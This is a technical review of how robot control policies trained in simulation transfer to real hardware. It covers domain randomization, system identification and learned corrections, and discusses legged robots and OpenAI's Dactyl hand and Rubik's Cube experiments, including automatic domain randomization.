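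Xie and colleagues also trained the good trotting design with randomized physics. In both simulation and on the robot, its top speed was 0.9 m/s, compared with 1.1 m/s without randomization. They did not publish the full set of disturbance tests for this version, so their evidence that randomization harms robustness comes mainly from designs that were already failing.

In another experiment, the team trained a policy with random delays of up to 20 ms and varied nothing else. The largest delay the policy tolerated rose from 17 to 32 ms, again both in simulation and on the robot. The team concludes that engineers should use simulated tests to find which errors break a policy, and randomize only those.

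### Why the verdicts are compatible

The Laikago's policy tolerated the differences between the robot and its simulator. The simulator closely matched the robot in the quantities that Xie and colleagues checked, whereas Peng's simulated arm moved visibly differently from the real one.

The tasks also differ in how much an error matters. Friction largely determines how far a pushed puck slides, and if it slides past the target, the arm has to move around it and push it back. Xie and colleagues did not test for friction because, in their experience, it had not been a significant problem for walking. Peng's policies did much worse on the robot unless training had included variable delays, which averaged only a few milliseconds, while Xie's tolerated a constant 17 ms delay without having trained with it. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of delay are not quite the same.

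Feedback explains some of the difference in sensitivity. When extra weight pushes the Laikago's body down, its joints fall short of their targets, and the feedback rule automatically increases the torque. The robot can therefore handle the extra weight without estimating it, changing its policy or being trained for robustness. Feedback can correct for an error only if the controller receives a signal of its effects early enough, which is why removing the velocity input hurt performance so much.

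Finally, the Laikago only had to stay upright for 10 seconds, while the arm had to finish with the puck within 7 cm of a point. If Xie and colleagues had scored their policies on how closely they followed a commanded speed, the tolerances might have been much smaller. They also warn that running and jumping would probably widen the reality gap, and they note that the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with a large control delay, needed random delays in training, while the larger ANYmal needed a better model of its motors.

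### The cost of a single cautious policy

The slower trot is an example of what roboticists call conservatism. A policy that has to work in many conditions, without information about which one applies, tends to act cautiously in all of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to choose one walking speed, and that every floor has a limit above which the robot slips and falls. Walking at v metres per second earns v points, and falling earns nothing. The real floor has a limit of 1.1 m/s. If training draws the limit evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, the chance that the robot stays upright at speed v (for speeds in that range) is 1.5 − v, so its average score is

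average score(v) = v × (1.5 − v)

This is largest at v = 0.75. The robot therefore walks at 0.75 m/s on a floor that allows 1.1 m/s, even though the real floor was well inside the training range. More training would not change the speed, because 0.75 m/s is optimal for the problem the engineers set.

The best speed also depends on the reward. If a fall subtracts 2 points, the best speed is 0.5 m/s, the limit of the most slippery floor in the range. If the engineers first measure the real floor and sample the limit only between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s, the best speed is 1.0 m/s, with or without the penalty. If they train only on the measured limit of 1.1 m/s, the robot walks at 1.1 m/s and falls if the true limit is slightly lower. A little randomization around the measured value protects against such measurement errors.

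Memory could recover some of the lost performance, as in the earlier example of the two grips. But the policy needs time to identify which floor it is on, and some tasks, such as a single jump, end too soon for that.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion*, saw this caution in the Darwin OP2, a small two-legged robot. They recorded the robot moving its joints while it hung in the air, and then standing and falling. They fitted their simulator to random subsets of these recordings and used the spread of the fitted values to set ranges for 14 simulator parameters. A policy trained across these ranges took small, conservative steps.

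Their alternative was a policy with three extra inputs that summarized the physics, so that it could learn a different gait for each setting. On the robot they tried 25 combinations of these numbers, which took less than 15 minutes, and kept the one that walked farthest. Over five runs of each policy, only this method got the robot to the edge of its board, 0.8 m away. A policy trained on the single best-fitting simulator also did not reach the edge. However, only the winning method used data from the 25 trials. The team argue, plausibly, that ordinary training on so little data could not have improved the other two, but the comparison still does not separate the effect of specialized gaits from that of extra real data.

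### Measuring the robot before training

Measurement has become more attractive because engineers can now run thousands of simulations in parallel to find the parameters that best reproduce a recording. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* for a Go2 carrying a 4.7 kg load, about a third of the robot's weight. They recorded the robot's movements under existing walking policies, then replayed the recorded commands in simulators with different masses, centres of mass, inertias and motor limits. They adjusted these values repeatedly to reduce the difference between the simulated and recorded movements.

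The parameters can be estimated only if they affect the recorded movements. Recordings of slow walking, for example, give little information about how the motors behave near their limits. In a second stage, the team therefore searched for commands whose results would be most sensitive to the unknown parameters, ran them on the robot and repeated the fit.

They then trained policies for several tasks, including a forward jump of 0.85 m and a jump with a turn of 135°, and ran them on the physical robots. The table gives the error divided by that of a policy trained with ordinary randomization on the manufacturer's model plus the load, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

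| Task | Same model, wider randomization | Fitted model | Fitted model after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following a commanded velocity | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following a commanded body tilt | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Humanoid robot following a velocity | 1.10 | 0.87 | not tested |

The comparison is fairly clean because the baseline and the policy with wider randomization used the same robot model and differed only in their ranges. The policies trained on fitted models used the same ordinary randomization as the baseline, so the experiment shows the value of better-centred ranges but doesn't show that engineers can drop randomization. Wider ranges helped in one task, body tilt, where they also beat the first fit. Sobanbabu and colleagues think the first recordings contained too little tilting to reveal the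 relevant parameters.

None of these policies received the robot's position in the room, so they could not correct a jump that was falling short of its target. This made the tasks much more sensitive to errors in the physics than the Laikago's trot was, which probably explains why wider ranges reduced accuracy so much on the jumps.

The choice of equations also mattered. Simulators often assume that a motor delivers the full torque commanded, but real motors fall short when the command is large. In a separate test, the team modeled torque with a curve that levels off at high commands, with separate limits for the hip, thigh and calf motors. The error fell to 0.55 times the baseline on the forward jump and 0.76 times on the turning jump. A simpler correction, which multiplied every torque by a constant, raised the errors to 1.30 and 1.54 times the baseline, so fitting the wrong equation can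 be worse than not fitting at all.

### How much measurement is enough

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, varied the amount of measurement and the width of randomization separately. Real robots are too slow for the hundreds of runs this needs, so they used a second simulator in place of the real world. The task was to control a pendulum whose mass and length the learner did not know. The true mass was 2.0 and the true length was 1.5, and the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both.

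They estimated the "real" pendulum's parameters from 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 recorded runs under random torques, then trained a policy on values drawn from a band around that estimate. The band had one of five widths, from zero to 50% on either side. They repeated each of the 25 combinations ten times. Scores are negative, and higher is better.

With no measurement and no randomization, the average score was −771. Measuring from five recorded runs raised it to about −420 and from ten to −344, after which further measurement hardly helped. Once there was any measurement, no randomization worked best, and the widest randomization band lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. After 50 runs, the estimates were still an average of 0.64 from the true values, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess, so even a rough measurement was enough for most of the gain.

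Without measurement, the band was centred on a wrong guess and did not contain the true pendulum. Rizvi and Tomar therefore also trained policies on masses and lengths drawn from 0.3 to 3.0, which does contain it. These policies scored −749, no better than having no data, within the experiment's uncertainty. They attribute this to conservatism, since a policy that handles the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. They add that the widest ranges may have needed longer training than the 75,000 steps every policy received.

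Randomization uses no time on the robot, so there is no budget to split, despite the paper's title. The practical choice is whether to widen the ranges after measuring, and in this experiment that was not worthwhile. The conditions strongly favoured measurement, though, because only two quantities were unknown and the simulator used exactly the same equations as the stand-in for reality. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this, and they expect randomization to be worth more when the simulator leaves something out. Yu and colleagues had met such a case on the Darwin robot. No single torque limit could be right, because the value that best fitted their recordings depended on whether the robot was touching the ground.

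### Learning a correction from real data

When no parameter setting reproduces the robot's behaviour, engineers can train a network to correct the simulator. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *ASAP* for Unitree's G1 humanoid, which learned to imitate athletes' movements from videos. They first trained policies in simulation with basic randomization, then ran them on the robot while a motion-capture system recorded its movements.

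When they replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, the simulated robot drifted away from the recording. They then trained a second network by reinforcement learning to add a small change to each action so that the simulated robot stayed close to the recorded one. If the real motors were weaker than the simulated ones, for example, this network would learn to weaken the commands. In symbols, the corrected simulator computes the next state as

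next state = f<sub>sim</sub>( s, a + π<sup>Δ</sup>(s, a) )

where f<sub>sim</sub> is the original simulator, s the state, a the policy's action and π<sup>Δ</sup> the correction. The team then froze the correction and continued to train the original policy in the corrected simulator with the same reward, so the task did not change. On the robot they ran only the policy, because the real physics already contains the effects that the correction imitates.

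For the broad comparison with other methods, the team again used a second simulator in place of the real world. All methods used the same reward. On the hardest motions in one of these tests, the average error in body position was 175 mm without correction, 186 mm with system identification and 129 mm with the learned correction. A policy trained and tested in the same simulator had an error of 116 mm, so the learned correction removed most of the gap. On easy motions, system identification did almost as well as the learned correction, with an error of 127 mm compared with 125 mm.

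Gao and colleagues also tested whether the correction helped only by making the policy more robust. They continued training with random noise added to the actions. Moderate noise lowered the error compared with no further training, but the best result, which the paper gives as 150 mm in one place and 173 mm in another, was still clearly worse than the correction's 126 mm. The correction was largest at the ankles and knees and differed between left and right, a pattern that uniform noise can't reproduce. But this noise was a crude form of randomization, and the paper does not compare the correction with randomizing masses and motor strengths over carefully chosen ranges.

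The tests on the physical G1 compared the corrected policy only with the same policy before correction. The error on a kick fell from 61 to 50 mm. On a one-legged balancing celebration, which was not used to train the correction, it fell from 159 to 112 mm. During data collection, the motors overheated and two robots broke. A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded motions, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, for which 100 were enough.

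Both of these 2025 projects kept some randomization, and many legged robots still rely heavily on it. Magnus and colleagues randomized the mass, centre of mass, foot size, joint friction and motor strength of their maze-exploring Go2, along with gravity, ground friction and action delay. They also delayed its terrain measurements by up to 60 ms, shifted its estimated position by up to 20 cm and pushed it at random. They present this randomization as how they transferred the policy to the real robot, but do not report a comparison without it.

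## Turning a block in a robot hand

OpenAI's robot hand, the example from the first section, is a harder test of randomized physics than the arm or the four-legged robot. The hand may drop the block after one bad movement, whereas the arm can try again after a bad push because the puck stays on the table. The fingers can also turn the block only through contacts, which simulators reproduce poorly. Andrychowicz and colleagues randomized both the appearance of the scene and its physics, then trained further policies with some of the variation left out and tried each one on the physical hand.

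### The hand and its two networks

OpenAI's system, Dactyl, used a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered hand with 24 joints. Twenty motors in the base move the joints by pulling on 40 tendons. A cage around the hand held three ordinary colour cameras and 16 motion-capture cameras that tracked small lights on the fingertips.

OpenAI ran the hand with two neural networks that it trained separately. The vision network took one picture from each colour camera and estimated the block's position and orientation. The control policy received that estimate and the fingertip positions from motion capture, but no pictures, and chose the next movement. For many tests, the team put motion-capture lights on the block instead of using the vision network, to measure the control policy by itself.

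The policy's input was only 22 numbers: 15 for the fingertips, 3 for the block's position and 4 for the rotation that would bring the block to its target. The team had also meant to include the block's own orientation but left it out by accident, and found that the omission made little difference. For each of 20 motor commands, the policy chose a small change of angle from 11 possible values.

The policy takes the remaining rotation as an input, so one policy can handle every target. Once the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target orientation, the hand received a new target. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, finds that later projects have kept or tightened this tolerance.

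In the reward described earlier, the angle is in radians, so turning the block towards a target adds at most about 3 points, less than the 5 for reaching it. The 20-point penalty for a drop cancels the reward from about three successes. Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step, which halves the weight of a reward or penalty about 28 seconds away. A risky movement that reached the current target but led to a drop ten seconds later would therefore still score badly.

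### What the simulator varied

The team calibrated the values at the centre of many ranges by recording a few minutes of each finger curling and stretching, replaying the same commands in the simulator, and adjusting 264 values until the simulated joints moved as much like the real ones as possible.

| Quantity | Variation, drawn once per episode |
|---|---|
| Block size | 0.95 to 1.05 times the standard value |
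| Masses of the block and the hand's segments | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times |
| Motor gain | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
| Joint limits | shifted by around 0.15 radians (9°) |
| Gravity, in each direction | shifted by around 0.4 m/s² |

These ranges are much narrower than those Peng and colleagues used for the puck, where the highest friction was 50 times the lowest. Here the ratio is less than 2. Peng's team had done little calibration, so they had less reason to trust the middle of their ranges.

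The simulator also lacked several effects of the real hand. The team added rough imitations of them:

- Backlash, which is slack in the tendons. When a motor reverses, it has to take up the slack before the joint moves. For each joint, the simulator tracked a number between −1 and 1 that described the slack. A command first pushed this number towards one end, and the joint moved only once it got there.
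- Delays. In each episode, every motor had a 50% chance of acting one step late, which is about 80 ms. The length of the steps also varied slightly.
- Imprecise motors, imitated by random noise on every command.
- Lost markers. Motion capture sometimes loses sight of a fingertip, so the simulator occasionally froze a fingertip's reported position for one second. It also froze the position whenever another finger or the block came too close to the marker.
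- Random pushes on the block, to stand in for everything else. A typical push was about a tenth of the block's weight in each direction and faded slowly.

The policy's measurements also contained noise. Part of the error stayed the same for the whole episode, like the error from a badly placed marker, and part changed at every step. For the block's position, the fixed part was around 5 mm and the changing part around 1 mm.

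For the vision network, the team varied the lights, the cameras, the materials and the image contrast. They let the robot be any colour but varied the hue of the block's faces by only 1% around its measured value. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so the network presumably needed the colours to tell the faces apart. This is the red-block problem from the section on textures, and the team solved it by barely randomizing the informative colours.

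### Results on the physical hand

A trial's score was the number of targets the hand reached in a row. The trial ended when the hand dropped the object, failed to reach a target within 80 seconds, or reached 50 targets. The team ran 100 trials of each policy in simulation and 10 on the robot.

| Task | Median in simulation | Median on the robot | Mean and standard deviation on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
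| Block, motion capture | 50 | 13 | 18.8 ± 17.1 |
| Block, motion capture, wrist locked | 50 | 28.5 | 26.4 ± 13.4 |
| Block, cameras | 33 | 11.5 | 15.2 ± 14.3 |
| Octagonal prism, motion capture | 30 | 5 | 7.8 ± 7.8 |

The drop from 50 to 13 may understate the loss in transfer, because trials stopped at 50 and the simulated hand might have continued. The transfer was still impressive, since the hand worked with no training on real data.

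The standard deviations are nearly as large as the means. In the first row, ten robot trials of the same network, with the same weights, reached 50 (the maximum), 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 targets. Ten such trials give only a rough estimate of the median. A standard confidence interval based only on the order of the results runs from 4 to 41, at about 98% confidence. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, similarly notes that when a success rate is near 50%, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way.

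The vision network's average error was 5.0 degrees and 9.3 mm on real pictures, compared with 2.7 degrees and 3.1 mm on pictures from the renderer used in its training. The position error was larger than the noise in the policy's training, yet the median fell only from 13 to 11.5 when cameras replaced motion capture. The team made the cameras' task a little easier by using a white background and wiping the block between trials. In early experiments, they also trained on a mixture of real and simulated pictures. OpenAI reported that the real pictures stopped helping as the simulated ones improved, and that small changes to the set-up made the real ones useless.

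The hand used several grips that people use, such as the tripod grip, and turned the block by pivoting it between two fingertips or letting gravity tip it. No human had demonstrated these movements, and the reward did not specify them. People usually pinch with the thumb and the index or middle finger, but Dactyl often used the thumb and little finger, probably because the Shadow hand's little finger has an extra joint.

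### Which randomizations the hand needed

The team trained separate policies with groups of randomizations left out to see which variation mattered. In the table, "added effects" means the effects listed above, from backlash to random pushes.

| Training | Block located by | Median on the robot | Worst and best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | motion capture | 13 | 1, 50 |
| Without observation noise | motion capture | 8.5 | 1, 45 |
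| Without physics randomization | motion capture | 2 | 1, 7 |
| Without added effects | motion capture | 2 | 0, 16 |
| No randomization | motion capture | 0 | 0, 6 |
| Everything | cameras | 11.5 | 1, 46 |
| Without observation noise | cameras | 3.5 | 0, 20 |

The hand results are strong evidence that randomization does more than teach a network to ignore appearances. The systems in the five motion-capture rows used no images, so random textures and lights could not have affected the result. Fixing the masses, friction, damping and other physical quantities instead of randomizing them still cut the median from 13 to 2.

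This comparison is also one of the more reliable ones in the study. The team alternated between the five motion-capture policies on the same robot in the same period, so wear affected all five about equally. If we compare randomly chosen trials, the fully randomized policy does better than the policy with fixed physics about 82% of the time and better than the policy without added effects about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. The added effects include lost markers, which are a sensing problem, so the second result is less clearly about mechanics. The team removed all of these effects together, so the experiment can't show whether backlash, delay or something else among them mattered most.

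Neither group could replace the other. A policy trained with all the added effects but fixed physics did about as badly as one trained with random physics but no added effects. For example, random pushes did not make up for a fixed friction value, nor did varying the friction make up for missing backlash.

Calibration alone was not enough either. The policy trained in the calibrated simulator without randomization failed to reach even one target in six of its ten trials. By contrast, Xie and colleagues found that their four-legged robot, the Laikago, walked immediately without randomized physics. Part of the reason may be that the engineers calibrated the hand's simulator with recordings of fingers moving in the air, which contain a lot of information about the motors and joints but almost none about how a fingertip slides on a block. The Laikago also had a feedback rule that corrected many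 errors automatically, while a small error in a finger's force can let the block slip out of reach.

The evidence on observation noise is weaker. With motion capture, the noise made little difference, and the fully randomized policy won only 54% of the pairs, which the team expected because motion capture is very precise. With cameras, removing the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. This fits their explanation that a policy needs to train on noisy estimates if it will receive them. But the fully randomized policy won about 74% of those pairs, which could still be chance with ten trials on each side.

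Every policy in the table trained with the same reward and the same kind of random targets, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether randomizing physics affects which goal a policy learns.

### What memory added

The team compared the LSTM control policy with one that had no memory and chose each movement from the current measurements alone. On the robot, the median number of rotations was 13 with the LSTM and 3.5 without memory. It fell to 3 when the team also removed the memory from the value network (the counterpart of the critic in Peng's system). OpenAI reported that in simulation the LSTM achieved about twice as many rotations as a policy without memory.

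The policies without memory often got stuck until time ran out, probably because they had no record of what they had just tried. If a push with the thumb fails because the block is unusually heavy, the hand ends up in nearly the same position, receives nearly the same measurements and tends to make the same push again.

The team also found that after five seconds of simulated handling, the LSTM's internal state could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest block was only about 10% larger than the smallest. The LSTM had picked up the size from the way the block moved, although the reward never depended on the network reporting it.

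This is why the result looks like adaptation rather than invariance. A lamp's brightness doesn't affect where the block is, so Dactyl's vision network should estimate the same position under every lamp. But the block's size and friction do affect how the fingers should move, so a control policy that treated every block alike would have to use one compromise for all of them, like the single grip in the earlier example.

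Paino, Petron and colleagues (2019) summed this up in *Learning Dexterity*, a set of slides on the project, by saying that a distribution of environments plus memory equals meta-learning, meaning that the network learns how to learn about each new environment. Memory on its own would not be enough. When the team trained in a simulator without randomization, the policies with and without memory learned equally fast and ended up equally good. With only one environment, training could build its properties into the weights, so the policy had nothing left to find out during an episode.

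However, predicting the block's size from the internal state shows only that the information was present, not that the policy used it to choose its movements. As with the puck, memory may also have helped in other ways, here by making up for noise, delays and lost markers. For example, if a fingertip's reported position freezes for a second, a network with memory can estimate where the fingertip has moved. The team did not report the direct test for adaptation described in the first section.

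The comparison on the robot has a further weakness. The team tested the policies with and without memory at different times, so a change in the hardware could explain some of the gap. Such changes can have a large effect. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the same LSTM policy on a modified set-up in 2019, it managed a median of only 2. But memory also helped in simulation, where the hardware plays no part. Together, the robot and simulated results are stronger evidence for memory than Peng's puck experiment, where the difference could easily have been chance.

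### The price of variety

Increasing the simulated experience from about 3 to about 100 years lengthened training from an hour and a half to 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics cards. Doubling both the cores and the cards made training about 1.8 times faster, but adding more brought smaller gains.

Computing time is now much less of an obstacle. Abuelsamen reports that a later simulator, which runs the physics on the graphics card, reproduced the simulated task in under an hour on a single card.

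Akkaya and colleagues later wrote that Dactyl's results had also taken several months of manual tuning, in which engineers adjusted the randomization, tested on the robot and adjusted again. The transfer was zero-shot in the sense that the networks never trained on real data, but the results of real trials influenced them indirectly, through the engineers who chose the ranges. A team with a simulator and no robot could not have followed this procedure.

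Some problems had nothing to do with learning. One engineer consistently got better results than his colleagues with the same policy, and OpenAI eventually found that his faster laptop hid a timing bug. Fixing the bug improved everyone's results. But when the team had the policy act every 40 ms instead of every 80 ms, it took longer to train and did not do noticeably better on the robot.

### How the hand failed

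Dactyl's failures fit only partly into the two groups from the first section: real values outside the training range, and effects that no parameter describes. A parameter the team left fixed counts here as having a training range of zero width.

| Failure | Probable cause | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the block caught in a screw hole | The simulated hand had no screw holes | No parameter |
| Sphere: only a few rotations in a row | The simulator's rolling parameters stayed fixed, or the sphere was more sensitive to flaws such as screw holes | Out of range, or no parameter |
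| Octagonal prism: median of 5 | The team had designed the ranges for the block | Possibly out of range, partly a harder task |
| Drops while the wrist tilted down | Some difference between the real and simulated wrist | Unclear |
| Drops soon after the start | The policy may have misjudged the environment | Neither |

The team continued training the block policy with a prism in place of the block and left the randomization ranges unchanged. The prism was harder even in simulation, where its median score was 30, so poor transfer is not the only reason for its low score on the robot. The team was surprised that the policy worked as well as it did and thought extra randomization might improve it.

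Drops during the wrist's downward tilt were the most common failure. The wrist probably carried the heaviest load of any joint, and it broke most often. The team therefore trained a policy with this joint locked. In simulation the average barely changed, from 43.4 targets to 44.2. On the robot the average rose from 18.8 to 26.4 and the median from 13 to 28.5. The ten trials for each policy took place at different times, so part of this improvement may be due to luck or to the hand being in better repair.

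If the improvement is real, the problem was probably a mismatch between the simulated and real wrists, because a wrist that was hard to use in itself would have caused drops in simulation too. A worn motor with less than 0.75 times its calibrated strength would have fallen outside the randomization range. If a tendon stretched under the weight of the hand and block, there was no parameter to randomize, because the simulator did not model stretching tendons. The team did not identify the cause, and locking the joint made that unnecessary. They had also left out the touch sensors because they could not simulate them well. Leaving out a part avoids the mismatch without widening any range, but the robot loses whatever that part could do.

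For the drops soon after the start, the team suggested instead that the policy may have misidentified some aspect of the environment. This can happen even when every physical value lies well inside its range, because the policy has to identify its environment by handling the block and has the least information in the first few seconds. A wider range could make this worse, since it leaves more possibilities to tell apart.

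## The Rubik's Cube hand and automatic domain randomization

In 2019, OpenAI ran ten more trials of its 2018 block-turning policy on the robot hand. The network was unchanged, but the median fell from 13 targets in a row to 2. Akkaya and colleagues presume that changes to the set-up caused the drop. Since 2018, the engineers had extended the rubber on the fingertips, fitted a larger pulley at the wrist, improved the parts that keep the tendons tight and retuned the limits on motor force. They made most of these changes to stop the hand from breaking.

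The team then trained a new policy for the changed hand, using an improved simulator and a larger network but keeping the randomization ranges that engineers had set manually in 2018. After almost two weeks of training, this policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation, the maximum, but a median of only 1 on the robot. The team attributed this gap to not having retuned the simulator and the ranges, which they had adjusted in 2018 to suit the hand as it then was. To avoid months of manual retuning, they used an algorithm called automatic domain randomization (ADR).

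### How the algorithm widens the ranges

ADR begins with a single simulated environment, in which every parameter has its calibrated value. Each parameter λ<sub>i</sub> has a lower edge φ<sub>i</sub><sup>L</sup> and an upper edge φ<sub>i</sub><sup>H</sup>, which are equal at the start. The simulator draws λ<sub>i</sub> evenly from the values between them. In about half of all episodes, the program tests one edge as follows:

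1. It draws every parameter from its current range.
2. It picks one parameter at random, picks the lower or upper edge at random, and sets the parameter to exactly that edge.
3. It runs the policy for one episode and adds the number of targets reached to a list kept for that edge.
4. Once the list holds 240 results, it averages them and empties the list. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the edge outwards by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the edge inwards by 0.02. Otherwise it leaves the edge alone.

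In the other half of the episodes, automatic domain randomization samples every parameter from its range. The policy trains on both kinds of episode, so one parameter is at an extreme in half of its training.

The size of the Rubik's Cube is an example. The simulator computes it as 57 mm × e<sup>0.15λ</sup>, so λ = 0 gives a 57 mm cube. With invented averages, three updates could go like this:

| Update | Edge tested | Average targets reached | New range of λ | Cube size | Log of the width |
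|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 to 0 | 57.00 mm | −∞ |
| 1 | upper | 23 | 0 to 0.02 | 57.00 to 57.17 mm | −3.9 |
| 2 | lower | 21 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 56.83 to 57.17 mm | −3.2 |
| 3 | upper | 9 | −0.02 to 0 | 56.83 to 57.00 mm | −3.9 |

Each step changes the largest or smallest cube size by only 0.17 mm. By the end of training, cube sizes ranged from 49 to 66 mm, which corresponds to λ between about −1 and 1. Each end of the range therefore moved outwards about 50 more times than inwards, which takes at least 12,000 test episodes per end.

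The team describes the width of all d ranges together with one number, the ADR entropy:

H = (1/d) Σ<sub>i</sub> log( φ<sub>i</sub><sup>H</sup> − φ<sub>i</sub><sup>L</sup> )

The entropy is the average of the logarithms in the last column of the table over all parameters, measured in nats per dimension. A range of width 1 contributes 0, and narrower ranges contribute negative numbers. An entropy of 0.39 means a typical width of e<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.5, and an entropy of −0.35 means about 0.7. The widths are in units of λ, which the engineers scaled separately for each parameter, so the entropy is more useful for comparing runs on one task than for comparing tasks.

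ADR's ranges for the block task ended up much wider than the hand-set ones. The block's size varied by about 16% in either direction instead of 5%, and its mass from roughly 0.3 to 2.3 times the standard value instead of 0.5 to 1.5. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², whereas in 2018 it had shifted by around 0.4 m/s².

The algorithm tests each edge with the other parameters drawn at random, so a policy can pass every test and still fail when several parameters are extreme together. It also can only widen a quantity that engineers have already built into the simulator. To imitate effects that were missing, the team added a second network that interfered with the hand:

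executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × interfering network's action

This network's weights were drawn at random for each episode and never trained. It also pushed and twisted the pieces of the cube. ADR set the strength of the interference, including α, in the same way as any other parameter. The team also tried training the network to be as disruptive as possible, but policies trained against random networks transferred better to other simulations. They think the variety of the networks mattered more than how disruptive each one was.

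### What wider ranges did for the block

The team first tested ADR on the block task, with ten robot trials per policy. The simulation scores in the table measure every policy on environments drawn from the hand-set ranges, which only the hand-set policy trained on.

| Training | Days | Entropy | Mean in simulation | Median on the robot | Worst and best trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 13.8 | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 1 | 0, 11 |
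| ADR, small | 0.6 | −0.88 | 21.0 | 0.5 | 0, 9 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 | −0.14 | 34.4 | 2 | 0, 12 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 | 0.13 | 40.5 | 11.5 | 2, 38 |
| ADR, XL | longer | 0.31 | 45.0 | 12.5 | 2, 42 |
| ADR, XXL | longer | 0.39 | 46.7 | 42 | 5, 50 |

The policy trained with hand-set ranges is best compared with the large ADR policy, because both had the same network design, training settings, computing power and training time. On the real hand, the median score was 1 for the hand-set policy and 11.5 for the ADR policy. If we pick one trial of each at random, the ADR policy does better about 88% of the time, counting ties as half, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The hand-set policy scored slightly higher in simulation, so a team without a robot would have picked the wrong policy.

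The rest of the table is weaker evidence that entropy itself improves transfer. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run, so the later ones had both wider ranges and more training. The XL and XXL policies trained for even longer, with about four times the computing power. Entropy rose by 0.18 from the large policy to XL while the median barely changed, then by only 0.09 from XL to XXL while the median more than tripled.

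The median of 42 is also sensitive to a single trial. Six of the ten XXL trials reached at least 41 targets and the other four reached 13 or fewer, so the median would have been 27 if one of the good trials had ended early. This policy still did far better than any other that the team ran on the 2019 hardware.

The team also tested whether gradual widening matters or only the final ranges do. They trained new policies from scratch on four fixed sets of ranges that ADR had reached earlier. The wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took, and the run that started with no randomization and widened gradually overtook all of them. They ran this test only in simulation. The result fits the common experience that learners progress faster when the difficulty rises with their skill. The team suspects that on a hard enough task, a policy trained directly on the widest ranges would never start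 learning.

### Why the vision network needed randomization

As in 2018, a vision network trained only on rendered pictures estimated where the cube was. The team also trained a version on pictures that were not randomized and compared the errors.

| Training pictures | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
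| Randomized | 6.5° | 7.8° | 2.6 mm | 6.5 mm |
| Not randomized | 4.0° | 128.8° | 3.0 mm | 69.4 mm |

Two random orientations differ by about 127° on average, so the network trained without randomization did no better than guessing on real photographs. In simulation, its orientation error was smaller than the randomized network's, so the simulated results did not reveal the problem. This failure was much more severe than those in the block experiments with physics, where policies trained without randomization still sometimes reached a few targets.

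ADR improved vision much less than control because the hand-set visual ranges were already good enough to leave little room for improvement. For vision, ADR widened the randomization ranges when at least 70% of the network's estimates met the target accuracy and narrowed them when 30% or fewer did. On the Rubik's Cube, the real-world orientation error fell from 7.8° with hand-set ranges to 7.5° with ADR, and the position error fell from 6.5 to 6.2 mm.

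### From a block to a Rubik's Cube

A Rubik's Cube is harder to handle than a block because it has moving parts. It has 26 small pieces, and turning one face partway locks the faces next to it. A careless push can also turn a face when the hand is only supposed to tip the whole cube. According to Akkaya and colleagues, a simulated hand could solve the cube in July 2017, two months after the project began, but the real hand took more than two years longer.

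The simulated cube had 66 degrees of freedom, each an angle that could change. The first version jammed too easily because its pieces had sharp edges, so the team bevelled the edges by about 1.4 mm. They calibrated the cube's physics only roughly and relied on ADR to cover the difference from the real cube.

The team modeled the hand more carefully. In the 2018 simulator, the two end joints of each finger bent by roughly equal amounts, while in the real hand, as in a human one, one joint bends before the other. The team added simulated tendons and pulleys to reproduce this, then recalibrated the joints. On a simplified cube with only two movable faces, the median number of successful turns on the robot rose from 5 to 15.5, with ten trials for each version. More randomization of friction or motor strength would probably not have reproduced the mechanism that links the joints, which the older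 simulator lacked.

For the main test, the team used one scramble of 26 quarter turns, the number that the hardest positions of the cube require. The hand also had to tip the cube 17 times to bring the right face to the top. Each turn or tip counted as one success, so the full scramble took 43 successes, and the team counted 22 as half a scramble. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent more than 128 seconds on one step, or reached 50 successes.

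| Training | Entropy | Face angles measured by | Median successes | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, about two weeks | −0.57 at most | sensors in the cube | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about two weeks | −0.08 | sensors in the cube | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL, months | 0.47 | sensors in the cube | 12.5 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL, months | 0.48 | sensors in the cube | 22 | 60% | 20% |
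| The same XXL policy | 0.48 | cameras | 10.5 | 20% | 0% |

The sensors were part of a commercial "smart" cube that reports over Bluetooth how far each face has turned. The original could report only whole quarter turns, so the team rebuilt its insides to measure angles to about 5 degrees. Cameras still tracked the position and orientation of the whole cube. In the last row, cameras also measured the face angles, and the hand never finished a full scramble. Even for this test, the team cut a corner off the centre sticker of each face, because a plain centre looks the same after every quarter turn.

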